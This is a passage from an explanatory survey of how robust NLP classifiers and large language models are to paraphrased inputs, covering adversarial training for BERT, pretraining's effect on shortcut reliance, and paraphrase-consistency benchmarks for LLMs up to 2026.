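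Researchers measured how often two attacks on BERT succeeded. The synonym attack succeeds when the model's output changes, and the antonym attack succeeds when the output stays the same.

| Training of BERT | Entailment, synonym | Entailment, antonym | Quora, synonym | Quora, antonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36.6% | 57.5% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| Standard adversarial training | 21.7% | 56.5% | 14.7% | 36.3% |
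| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 4.8% | 50.1% |
| Balanced adversarial training | 25.7% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 16.2% |

SAFER made BERT much less oversensitive but more overstable on both tasks. It had the same effect on RoBERTa, raising the antonym attack's success rate on entailment from 55.9% to 67.2%. Accuracy on ordinary data doesn't reveal the problem, since BERT's accuracy stayed within a point of its normal level under every kind of training in the table.

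But the trade-off isn't inevitable. Chen and colleagues' figures clearly show only SAFER leaving models more exposed to antonyms, though they describe standard adversarial training as having the same effect. Standard adversarial training, which adds rewrites that fool the model, made BERT less overstable on Quora questions and hardly changed its overstability on entailment. For RoBERTa, it raised the antonym attack's success rate by only one or two points.

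The strength of the training may explain the difference. SAFER reduced the success of synonym attacks far more, and when Chen and colleagues trained with SAFER in smaller batches, synonym attacks succeeded less often and antonym attacks more often. The kind of change to the text matters too. When they added or removed negations instead of swapping in antonyms, they found a trade-off on Quora questions but no significant one on entailment.

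Their remedy, balanced adversarial training, uses both kinds of rewrite. For each input x, the program makes a synonym rewrite x_s and an antonym rewrite x_a. The better of two versions adds the loss

max(0, d(x, x_s) + m − d(x, x_a))

where d is the distance between two representations, from 0 to 1, and the margin m is 1. If the synonym rewrite is at distance 0.3 and the antonym rewrite at 0.1, the loss is 0.3 + 1 − 0.1 = 1.2. Moving them to 0.1 and 0.9 reduces it to 0.2. This is a contrastive loss like ConClaT's, but the unrelated example is now a small change to the input itself.

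Balanced training lowered both attack rates from their normal levels but lost much of SAFER's protection against synonyms. The synonym attack on entailment succeeded 25.7% of the time, compared with 10.6% under SAFER. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the use. A spam filter faces people who deliberately search for synonyms, while a system that finds duplicate questions may do more harm by merging two questions with opposite meanings.

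These results have the same limitation as the augmentation results, because the antonyms used in training and testing both came from WordNet. A model could learn to react to WordNet's antonym pairs and still miss a reversal that uses no antonym, such as swapping New York and Florida in a question about flights.

The best possible antonym score is also unknown, because not every antonym changes the correct label. Chen and colleagues reduced these cases by testing only entailment pairs not labelled neutral and Quora pairs labelled duplicates, but they don't report how many remained. The fall from 44.9% to 16.2% on Quora questions is probably an improvement. But if more than 16.2% of the original pairs had an antonym rewrite that left the correct label unchanged, part of the fall would be new oversensitivity.

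## Whether large-scale pretraining made models steadier, 2019 to 2021

Training a model on rewritten text helps mainly with the kinds of rewriting used in that training. Pretraining seemed to offer a way around that limit. The text used to pretrain BERT and similar models contains many ways of saying the same thing, so a pretrained model might treat paraphrases alike without any training aimed at them.

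That hope combines three claims about a pretrained model:

- Accuracy: it gets more reworded inputs right than an older model does.
- Drop: it loses less accuracy than an older model when the wording changes.
- Flips: it changes fewer of its outputs when the wording changes.

The accuracy claim is the easiest to satisfy. A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 85% on altered inputs is still more accurate than one that falls from 75% to 73%, although it loses more. Accuracy can also drop only slightly when many predictions change, because wrong answers that become right can offset right answers that become wrong.

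### One drop on several scales

Even the size of a drop depends on how we measure it. Gan and Ng tested BERT and two older models, DrQA and BiDAF, on their reworded SQuAD questions. The table shows each model's drop, calculated from its F1 scores in three ways. The shortfall is a perfect score of 100 minus the model's F1.

| Test | Model | Points lost | Share of F1 lost | Growth in shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
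| Close paraphrases | BERT | 3.15 | 3.5% | 34% |
| Close paraphrases | DrQA | 2.00 | 2.6% | 8% |
| Close paraphrases | BiDAF | 3.34 | 4.3% | 14% |
| Borrowed words | BERT | 26.13 | 29% | 244% |
| Borrowed words | DrQA | 32.08 | 40% | 169% |
| Borrowed words | BiDAF | 43.25 | 53% | 234% |

BERT and BiDAF lost about the same number of points on close paraphrases. BERT started 9.22 points short of 100 and BiDAF started 23.15 points short, so similar losses increased BERT's shortfall by a third and BiDAF's by a seventh. DrQA lost the least on every measure, though the differences between the models are small for a test of 1,062 questions.

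BERT lost 17 fewer points than BiDAF on the questions written to mislead, but its shortfall still grew most on those questions.

The right measure depends on how rewording causes errors. If every correct answer has the same chance of becoming wrong, a model with more correct answers will lose more points, so the share of F1 lost is the fairest comparison. If rewording multiplies a model's errors by some factor, the growth in its shortfall from a perfect score shows that factor. A user who only wants to know how many more wrong answers to expect needs the drop in F1 points.

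None of these measures counts flips, the questions a model gets right in one wording and wrong in the other. On the close paraphrases, BERT could have flipped on anywhere from 40 to 388 questions, and BiDAF on 42 to 726. BERT's upper limit is lower because it made fewer errors on each wording, but the scores don't show where either model falls in its range.

### New subjects and new writers

The best-known evidence for pretraining comes from a different kind of test. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, compared thirteen models on seven datasets, training them on one kind of text and testing them on another. In one test, a sentiment model trained on short reviews by professional critics and then labelled long reviews by ordinary filmgoers. (Transformers are the type of network that BERT and its relatives use.)

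The pretrained models' performance often fell much less. On a sentence-similarity task, a recurrent network's performance fell by more than 35%, while RoBERTa's rose slightly. BERT trained on entailment pairs from telephone conversations scored 81.4% on new telephone pairs, 82.3% on pairs from letters and 80.8% on pairs from face-to-face conversations.

Larger versions of BERT did not have a smaller performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar text. RoBERTa did better than the large version of BERT, which Hendrycks and colleagues attribute partly to its larger and more varied pretraining data. The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because the GloVe word vectors used by some of the older models were trained on about 840 billion tokens, compared with about 3 billion for BERT.

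A change of domain doesn't test rewording, however, because a letter and a telephone conversation don't mean the same thing, so there are no equivalent pairs on which to count flips. A model that stays accurate on letters could still answer two phrasings of the same sentence differently. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out paraphrase attacks, including the 2018 rewrite rules, because they considered adversarial examples often remote from real use.

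Their results do bear on one part of the problem, because some of the loss on the human rephrasings of visual questions probably came from an unfamiliar style, and a model that handles new styles well should lose less. But the advantage may not extend to every kind of unfamiliar text. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, compared ten models on noisy data and found the pretrained ones less robust than the older ones.

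### What a model's accuracy already predicts

In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) changed the text while keeping everything else as constant as they could. They followed the original SQuAD procedure to collect new questions about Wikipedia articles, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. They then used these questions to test more than 100 models that other researchers had submitted to the SQuAD leaderboard.

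On the new Wikipedia questions, the models scored nearly as well as on the original test. They lost an average of 3.8 F1 points on the newspaper articles, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. The researchers answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves and lost only 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points. Questions that are harder for everyone therefore can't explain most of the models' loss.

Whether BERT was steadier than BiDAF again depends on the measure. On Amazon reviews, a large BERT model fell from 92.7 to 80.8 and a version of BiDAF fell from 77.2 to 56.2. BERT lost fewer points (11.9 against 21.0), but its shortfall from 100 grew by a larger percentage (163% against 92%).

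Miller and colleagues used another scale, probit, that helps reconcile these figures. Suppose that question difficulty follows a bell curve, and that a model correctly answers every question below some cut-off. We can then use its score to work out where the cut-off lies, in standard deviations from the middle of the curve. A score of 50% puts it at 0, and 84% at about 1. Because most questions lie near the middle, lowering the cut-off by a fixed distance reduces the score by more points there than it does far out on the easy side.

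On this scale, BERT's cut-off fell by 0.58, from 1.45 to 0.87, and BiDAF's fell by 0.59, from 0.75 to 0.16. The change of text affected the two models about equally, and BERT lost fewer points because it started with a higher score. This pattern roughly held across all the models. When Miller and colleagues plotted the models' Amazon scores against their original scores on the probit scale, the slope was 0.95, close to the 1 that equal shifts would produce.

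The same calculation on Gan and Ng's close paraphrases gives shifts of 0.17 for BERT, 0.11 for BiDAF and 0.06 for DrQA. On the borrowed-word questions, it gives 0.91 for both BERT and DrQA and 1.20 for BiDAF. BERT therefore has no clear advantage over both older models on either set after adjusting for its higher starting score.

Miller and colleagues also tested their models on Jia and Liang's distracting sentences. Ordinary F1 explained 73% of the variation in F1 under attack, compared with 89–99% of the variation on the four new test sets. Models with similar ordinary F1 could therefore differ more in how much the distracting sentences lowered their scores.

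Miller and colleagues also checked whether the new questions were worded less like the passages, using a measure introduced with SQuAD of how much a question's grammatical structure differs from that of the sentence that answers it. They used each model's SQuAD scores at each level of difference to predict its loss on the Reddit questions. The predicted loss averaged 1.9 points, compared with an actual 14.0. Differences in structure between question and answer, which paraphrasing can create, therefore explain little of the drop.

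### A few examples that contradict the shortcut

PAWS and HANS, which test reliance on shared words, expose overstability rather than flips. Some pretrained models had done better on such tests than older models, and Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) investigated why in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*.

The study compared two sizes of BERT with two sizes of RoBERTa, which had been pretrained on ten times as much text. It also included a BERT model trained from random weights, without pretraining. Each model was trained on ordinary sentence pairs, either entailment pairs from MNLI or question pairs from Quora. The figures are average accuracies over five runs.

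| Model | MNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS-QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT, smaller version | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT, larger version | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa, smaller version | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa, larger version | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Pretraining clearly helped on HANS, where a model that always follows the shared-word shortcut scores 50% and the larger RoBERTa model scored 77.1%. But if RoBERTa got everything right in the half where the shortcut works, it got only about 54% right in the other half.

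On PAWS-QQP, pretraining made no consistent difference. The smaller BERT scored 4.5 points below the same model without pretraining, and every model scored below the 50% expected from random guessing. The higher score may not mean that the model without pretraining handled word order better. It was less accurate at recognising paraphrases in general, and a model more prone to wrongly reject pairs scores higher on a test where most pairs should be rejected.

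Tu and colleagues traced the gain on HANS to the training data. MNLI's 393,000 training pairs include 727 in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise but the premise does not entail it. (The HANS paper reports 261, using a different counting method.) These pairs contradict the shortcut, and Tu and colleagues suspected that pretrained models were better at learning from them.

To test this, they removed non-entailed pairs from the training data, starting with those that had the highest share of the hypothesis's words in the premise. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more. After they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models scored close to 50%, no better than BERT without pretraining. Removing the same number of random examples did little harm.

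This supports the explanation. But 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, far more than the 727 clearest counterexamples, so the pretrained models must also have learned from pairs that shared most but not all of their words.

Tu and colleagues trained BERT on the Quora pairs together with several entailment datasets, which raised its accuracy on PAWS-QQP from 36.1% to 45.9%. They then removed 228 Quora pairs that had identical words but different meanings, less than a tenth of a percent of the Quora training data. Accuracy fell to 38.2%, erasing most of the gain. Removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%.

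The results within HANS fit the same account, since the smaller BERT improved most where the training data had the most counterexamples. About 85% of the 727 counterexamples rearrange or skip words, and few contradict the assumption that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. The model scored 75.8% on the part of HANS that corresponds to the first group and 52.7% on the part that corresponds to the second.

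Tu and colleagues argue that the roughly 250 counterexamples in the Quora data didn't help pretrained models with PAWS because PAWS takes more examples to learn. They trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each of HANS and PAWS. All the models quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS, which comes from a handful of templates, but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 for HANS, and accuracy fell as sentences got longer and more complex.

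Rare examples also take longer to learn. BERT's accuracy on ordinary data levelled off after about three passes through the training set, but its accuracy on HANS and PAWS kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stops training when accuracy on ordinary data stops improving would miss that gain.

Tu and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps a model learn more from a few examples but does not let it handle patterns it never saw in fine-tuning. If the same holds for paraphrases, a pretrained model would still need some varied wording in its fine-tuning data, though they did not test this directly.

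### A hundred copies of BERT

Most comparisons of this period used one trained copy of each model. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed how unreliable that can be by fine-tuning BERT on MNLI 100 times from the same pretrained weights. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the final layer, which turns BERT's output into a label.

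All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI pairs. The table shows their accuracy on five kinds of HANS pair where the shared-word shortcut fails.

| Example of a wrong inference | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The doctor visited the lawyer" → "The lawyer visited the doctor" | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| "The tourist by the manager saw the artists" → "The artists saw the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
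| "The actors saw the author who the judge advised" → "The author saw the judge" | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| "The doctors saw the athlete and the judge" → "The athlete saw the judge" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| "The student was stopped by the doctor" → "The student stopped the doctor" | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The original HANS study reported that BERT got every swap of subject and object wrong. That score was at the bottom of the range across copies of the model, and an average copy got about one in five right. The copies failed much more consistently on passive sentences, where none scored above 4%.

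Accuracy on the swaps had a standard deviation of 17 points across copies. The difference between two random copies therefore has a standard deviation of about 24 points, even though they have the same design and pretraining. If one copy of BERT beats one copy of an older model by 20 points on such a test, the gap may be due to chance.

The copies also provide a baseline for label flips. On ordinary MNLI pairs, two copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average, so retraining alone changed nearly 7% of the labels. All 100 copies were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs and all were wrong on 526. On the other 28%, some copies were right and others were wrong. If paraphrasing changed 7% of a model's labels on the same task, its effect would be about as large as that of retraining.

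McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end at many solutions that fit the data equally well. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues that supports this. If we picture each setting of a model's weights as a point on a landscape, with the training loss as its height, the copies that follow the shortcut lie in one valley and those that use sentence structure in another.

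### How close paraphrases lie inside a model

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Question-Answering Models to Paraphrased Questions*, Alting von Geusau and Bloem (2021) collected pairs of SQuAD questions with similar meanings but different sentence structures. They gave the questions to three pretrained models, BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet, and plotted each model's internal representations of them. Only BERT's representations suggested that it recognised paraphrases effectively. The models' performance fell on a separate set of paraphrased questions.

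All three models had been pretrained on large amounts of text, so pretraining alone does not give paraphrases similar representations. The BERT finding is also limited because it comes from looking at plots. Burdick, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2022), in *Using Paraphrases to Study Properties of Contextual Embeddings*, examined words in aligned paraphrases and found that BERT often gives synonyms surprisingly different representations. Whole questions could still have similar representations when their individual words do not. But neither result shows whether the answers match, since a model can represent two questions similarly and still choose different parts of the passage.

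### Size, data and length of training

BERT differs from BiDAF in size and design as well as in pretraining, so comparing them can't show which of these matters. Design can matter a great deal, since DIIN, a small network with no pretraining, nearly matched BERT after both were trained on PAWS. The HANS results roughly separate some of the other factors.

| Change | Gain on HANS | What differs |
|---|---|---|
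| BERT without pretraining → smaller BERT | 12.6 points | Pretraining |
| Smaller BERT → larger BERT | 8.9 points | Size |
| Larger BERT → larger RoBERTa | 5.7 points | Mainly the amount and variety of pretraining text |
| Smaller BERT, 3 passes → up to 20 passes | 5.8 points | Length of fine-tuning |

The last row compares Tu and colleagues' result with the average of McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT, about 56.7%. The comparison is approximate because the two groups used different software. Tu and colleagues compared their result with the 53.8% from the original HANS study. This gives a larger gain, 8.7 points, because that study's copy of BERT was a little worse than average.

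Longer fine-tuning therefore helped about as much as pretraining on ten times as much text. Researchers who fine-tuned one model for longer than another could easily mistake the effect for a benefit of pretraining.

It remained unclear whether larger models were steadier. They did better on HANS but hardly better on PAWS, and Hendrycks and colleagues found that size did not help when the domain changed. Larger models can also vary more between runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each size of BERT on a paraphrase identification dataset. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger.

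By 2021 there was good evidence that pretrained models usually got more reworded inputs right than earlier models did, with PAWS as the main exception. The evidence was mixed on whether their scores also fell less when the inputs changed. They often lost fewer points under a change of domain, but on SQuAD their higher starting scores accounted for most of that advantage, and on Gan and Ng's close paraphrases BERT's score fell no less than DrQA's.

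The claim about flips had the least evidence. The strongest evidence was that a visual question-answering model with a BERT question encoder scored 12 points higher than BAN on CS(4), but the two models differed in more than pretraining. CheckList gave failure rates for BERT and RoBERTa, but not for versions of them without pretraining. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would take one network with and without pretraining, fine-tune each version several times, and count the changed answers on the same checked paraphrases.

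Pretraining also didn't make special training unnecessary. *Ask me in your own words* reports that the pretrained model T5 became more robust to reworded questions after training on paraphrases. Some of the remaining weakness may come from fine-tuning itself. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) compared more than 350 models on 16 question-answering datasets and found that models given only an instruction or a few examples in the prompt held up better on unfamiliar data than fully fine-tuned ones.

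## The same tests on large language models, 2021 to 2026

Fine-tuning fixes a classifier's task. A model that infers its task from the input can also fail by performing the wrong task when the user rewords the request.

### When the question names the task

The Natural Language Decathlon, or decaNLP, is a 2018 benchmark that gives a single model ten tasks, each framed as question answering. The model receives a text and a question such as "Is this sentence positive or negative?" or "What is the summary?", which is its only indication of the task. In *Ask me in your own words*, Hudson and Al Moubayed had crowd workers reword the questions for the seven tasks whose question has a fixed form. They checked the rewordings by hand and kept 73.1% of them. Another 20.3% weren't paraphrases of the original question, and the rest were ungrammatical or duplicates. The resulting collection, PQ-decaNLP,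 has 100 wordings per task, 70 for training and 30 for testing.

They tested MQAN, a recurrent network built for the benchmark, and T5, a pretrained transformer.

| Task | MQAN, original | MQAN, reworded | T5, original | T5, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 86.4 | 23.4 | 91.2 | 89.9 |
| Textual entailment | 69.2 | 43.4 | 76.8 | 73.3 |
| Summarisation | 24.6 | 8.4 | 31.9 | 22.7 |
| English to German | 13.7 | 2.8 | 31.8 | 25.6 |
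| English to database query | 58.7 | 55.8 | 58.9 | 57.9 |
| Tracking a customer's requests | 84.1 | 71.2 | 85.3 | 75.1 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 48.4 | 40.0 | 54.9 | 44.2 |
| **Total** | **385.1** | **245.0** | **430.8** | **388.7** |

The tasks use different kinds of score, so the totals are only a rough guide. MQAN's 23.4% on sentiment is far below the 50% it would get by guessing between the two labels. About 73% of the reworded sentiment questions changed the order of something, usually by asking whether a sentence was "negative or positive" instead of "positive or negative". When Hudson and Al Moubayed restored the original order of the labels, accuracy rose to 61.6%. MQAN had apparently learned each label's position in the question rather than its meaning, which was enough when the wording stayed the same.

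MQAN also confused its two translation tasks. In training, the request for German was a command ("Translate from English to German") and the request for a database query was a question. When the request for a query was reworded as a command, MQAN's output contained German words.

T5 lost 42.1 points in total, compared with 140.1 for MQAN. Changing the order of the labels no longer caused the largest loss. T5 still lost about ten points on each of three tasks.

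### What changed when the input became a prompt

Users describe a task to a large language model in a prompt and usually supply no training examples, so the model has no fixed question to memorise. This makes a drop in accuracy on paraphrased questions harder to interpret. A BERT model fine-tuned on SQuAD has been trained on questions worded like the originals, so we would expect it to do worse on unfamiliar wordings. A prompted model has had no such training, so the original wording should have no advantage over a good paraphrase.

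Benchmark questions and their answers circulate on the web and can end up in a model's pretraining text. A model that has memorised a question's original wording may then fail on a paraphrase. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, looked for signs of this by checking whether paraphrasing hurt more models on older benchmarks, which have had longer to leak. The correlation was in the expected direction but was only −0.33. With six benchmarks, it would have to be above about 0.81 or below about −0.81 to be distinguishable from chance.

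The classifiers of 2018 chose from fixed labels, but a language model writes text, and a program has to find the answer in it. If the program extracts the wrong answer, the error can look like a flip. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, asked for the letter of a multiple-choice option and had to stop the program from reading the "A" in "Answer: C" as a choice of option A. Even then, some of the models' errors seemed to come from the strict answer format.

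Language models normally choose each word at random, favoring likelier words, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Testers now also use language models to write paraphrases, and sometimes to judge them. This makes tests with hundreds of thousands of paraphrases practical, but people don't read most of them.

### Repeating the same wording

If a model sometimes gives different answers to the same prompt, a tester can't attribute every changed answer to a paraphrase. Suppose a model answers A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and a paraphrase has no effect on these probabilities. If the tester samples one answer to each wording, the two answers will still differ 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time.

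Let p_c be the probability of answer c to the original wording, and q_c its probability for the rewrite. Then:

- one answer to each wording disagree with probability 1 − Σ_c p_c q_c
- two answers to the original disagree with probability 1 − Σ_c p_c²
- two answers to the rewrite disagree with probability 1 − Σ_c q_c²

The average of the last two is the repeated-run baseline. Subtracting it from the first leaves

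½ Σ_c (p_c − q_c)²

which is zero if the wording makes no difference and positive otherwise. To estimate it, a tester has to run each wording at least twice. The table shows some invented cases with two possible answers.

| P(A), original | P(A), rewrite | Disagreement between wordings | Disagreement between repeats | Effect of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 32% | 32% | 0 points |
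| 0.80 | 0.60 | 44% | 40% | 4 points |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 82% | 18% | 64 points |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 50% | 50% | 0.04 points |

Many testers avoid the problem by setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. The model then always picks the most probable word, and repeated runs should agree. But in the last row of the table, a model at temperature zero would answer A to one wording and B to the other, even though the rewording barely changed its probabilities. CheckList's rule that a probability must move by more than 0.1 to count as a failure was meant for such cases.

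The accuracy of recent models varies little between identical runs. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) reports differences of 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points, with standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.6 points, for models such as Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek Chat 3.2. A one-point drop after rewording might therefore be ordinary variation between runs, but a five-point drop would be well outside that range.

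A model's accuracy can stay steady while its individual answers change, though. If a model answered 100 of 1,000 questions by tossing a coin and always answered the others the same way, its accuracy would have a standard deviation of only 0.5 percentage points, but about 50 answers would change between right and wrong from one run to the next. A study of flips therefore needs a baseline for individual answers as well as for accuracy.

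People's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, but not entirely at random. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), participants saw some everyday reasoning questions twice. A wrong answer the first time made a second wrong answer about 3.8 times as likely, so inattention can't explain all of their errors.

### Small rewordings still change answers

Small rewordings still flipped answers in tests from 2023 to 2025, as they had in 2018, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how the testers chose the rewrites. In *Are Machine Reading Comprehension Systems Robust to Context Paraphrasing?*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2023) back-translated whole SQuAD passages and left the questions unchanged. They kept passages that still contained the accepted answers to at least one question. A fine-tuned RoBERTa model lost about 2% of its F1 when the passages were translated through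 Spanish, French, German, Italian, Dutch or Swedish, but 20% when they were translated through Hindi.

Wu and colleagues then built a harder set of 158 questions, drawn from those that RoBERTa had answered correctly with the original passage and wrongly with the paraphrase. On this set, the other five fine-tuned models they tested lost between 42% and 50% of their F1. DeBERTa, for example, fell from 93.6 to 49.7. The gap between 2% and nearly 50% comes mostly from how the questions were selected, as it did with the synonym attacks.

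Lunardi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks. They tested 34 models on the original questions and all the paraphrases, without selecting for failures and with random sampling turned off. On average, a model gave different answers to different wordings of 15–30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

A question counts toward that figure if even one of the six wordings gets a different answer. If five wordings get one answer and the sixth gets another, the answers differ for 5 of the 15 pairs of wordings. If the answers split three and three, they differ for 9 pairs. Two wordings picked at random would therefore get different answers on somewhere between 5% and 20% of the questions.

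The average also includes models that seem to have had little chance of changing their answers. Six of the 34 have almost identical accuracies on each benchmark, all between 22% and 27%, as would happen if they always chose the same option number. If those six never changed their answers, the other 28 on average gave more than one answer to about 18–36% of the questions.

Navarro Carranza used one paraphrase per question and two models with about seven billion parameters each. Each model paraphrased school science questions from the ARC benchmark for the other to answer.

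| Model answering | Questions | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Easy | 90% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Challenging | 89% | 83% |
| Mistral-7B | Easy | 84% | 74% |
| Mistral-7B | Challenging | 75% | 69% |

Each set had about 300 questions, so a six-point drop means about 18 fewer correct answers. The models ran at temperature zero, so random sampling can't explain the drops. If a paraphrase repeatedly failed some automatic checks, Navarro Carranza used the original question instead, which makes the measured drop slightly smaller than it would be with paraphrases alone.

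These models are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so the results aren't estimates for those. They also can't be compared directly with the 2019 results, because the questions, paraphrases and scoring all differ. But Zhang, Zhou and colleagues still found changed answers in newer models in 2026, using their questions about microscope slides.

### What average accuracy leaves out

Accuracy understates inconsistency in language models, as it did in classifiers. Across the 34 models that Lunardi and colleagues tested, accuracy averaged about 59% on the original questions and 54% on the paraphrases. The two averages may not cover exactly the same questions, but the fall is clearly smaller than the share of questions to which the models gave more than one answer. Navarro Carranza found that a sizeable minority of changed answers went from wrong to right, which partly offsets the losses.

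The changes matter less to someone who only wants to know which model is best. Lunardi and colleagues ranked the models by accuracy on the original questions and again on the paraphrases. The two rankings agreed with a Kendall's τ above 0.9 on every benchmark, so at least 95% of model pairs stayed in the same order.

They also report that paraphrasing lowered the scores of most models, for example 28 of 34 on MMLU, a benchmark of school and professional subjects. That count doesn't show how large the drops were, and even a very small drop could count. They compared each original score with 1,000 scores from random mixtures of wordings, which hardly vary when there are so many questions. If a model's success depended on the wording for a fifth of 14,000 questions, and it had an even chance on each of those, the middle half of the mixed scores would span only about 0.25 points.

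*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) measured inconsistency directly. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each paraphrased about 31,600 multiple-choice questions once. Llama-3.1-8B then answered the original and both paraphrases of each question, with the options in eight different orders. Choi called a wording "perfectly correct" if Llama was right in all eight orders, and kept a question only if one or two of its three wordings passed. This left 10,274 questions, about a third of the total.

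The third counts a question as inconsistent if the model gets one wording right in all eight orders of the options and another right in seven. A single miss like that may have more to do with the order than with the wording, so the third is not a flip rate for rewording. Scores on RoParQ also don't show how models perform on ordinary questions, because the collection contains only questions that caused trouble for one particular model.

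To score other models, Choi calculates the accuracy for each wording of a question across the eight orders, takes the standard deviation of the three accuracies, and averages this over all questions. His published measure is

XParaCon = −log₂(average standard deviation)

so a higher score means more consistency, and each additional point means half the spread. If a model is right in all eight orders for two wordings and in four orders for the third, the accuracies are 1, 1 and 0.5. Their standard deviation is about 0.24, which would give an XParaCon of 2.1. The average spread is easier to read than its logarithm, so the tables below convert the scores back into percentage points.

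A model can be consistent without being accurate. On mathematics questions, Mistral-7B was right only 34.4% of the time and had an average spread of 15.1 points, while Llama-3.1-8B was right 73.8% of the time and had a spread of 26.4 points. Part of the difference in spread arose because Choi chose questions on which Llama was inconsistent. But a model that gets every wording wrong also has a spread of zero, which is why the 2019 consensus score counted only correct answers.

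### Right every time

The best models of late 2026 are much less likely to give wrong answers, even to questions chosen because other models had got them wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts. In one, the model has to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with one original and three variants. An original qualified only if at least one answer was wrong when five models from earlier in 2026 each tried it four times.

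They report three measures:

- pass@1 is the share of prompts that a model answers correctly on a single try.
- Family pass@4 gives credit for success within four tries, and so measures what the model is capable of.
- Family pass⁴ is the share of families in which the model is right on all four tries at all four prompts, which makes 16 answers.

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and 100% on family pass@4. Their family pass⁴ scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 85.8%. With 136 families, the margin of error on each of those scores is about four to seven points, so the order of models with similar scores is uncertain.

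An all-or-nothing score over 16 answers is bound to be lower than a score for single answers, so the fall from 97% to 86% is not surprising. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its errors fell at random, it would get all 16 answers in a family right only 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It did so 92.4% of the time, so its errors must be concentrated in a small number of families.

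Two different kinds of unreliability would produce these figures. The first is sensitivity to the variant. If Astra always failed on one prompt and never on the other three in each of the 7.6% of families where it fell short, its overall error rate would be 7.6% ÷ 4 = 1.9%, close to the actual 2.2%. The second is inconsistency on the same input. If Astra got each prompt in those families wrong 29% of the time, whichever variant it saw, its error rate would again be 2.2%.

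Pass@1 and family pass⁴ alone can't separate the effect of rewording a prompt from the effect of repeating it. Pass⁴ for single prompts would distinguish the two models. The first would get about 98% of prompts right on all four tries, and the second about 94%.

Faisal describes the variants as changing the wording, the objects or the layout while the logic stays the same, so even a clear difference between variants wouldn't show the effect of wording alone. A question about different objects can have a different correct answer, so most families are not sets of paraphrases. The exam measures whether a model can be trusted with a type of simple task, which is broader than invariance.

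Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. The exam has 316 prompts with pictures and 228 with text only (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Text prompts were therefore 42% of the exam but accounted for at most 27% of the errors, so answers to text prompts were at most about half as likely to be wrong as answers to prompts with pictures. Memorisation is unlikely to have helped much, since 432 of the 544 prompts are private.

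People also make mistakes on these questions. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models. If their errors were independent, they would get 16 out of 16 only about 21% of the time. People's errors probably cluster too, so the true figure is probably higher, but the estimate is still a reason not to treat 100% as the human level.

### Shared words and familiar patterns

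Models in 2023 still relied on words that a question shares with the passage. One SQuAD passage says that a professor died in 1803 and that Joseph Willard, the president of Harvard, died a year later, in 1804. RoBERTa correctly dated Willard's death to 1804. The paraphrase puts 1803 just before Willard's name and moves 1804 to a later clause about the battle over the two men's successors. RoBERTa then answered 1803, although "a year later" still gives the right year.

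Wu and colleagues read 50 of the failures and identified three likely causes. The paraphrase had replaced key words in the sentence containing the answer, changed that sentence's structure, or given another sentence more words in common with the question. Jia and Liang did the last of these on purpose in 2017.

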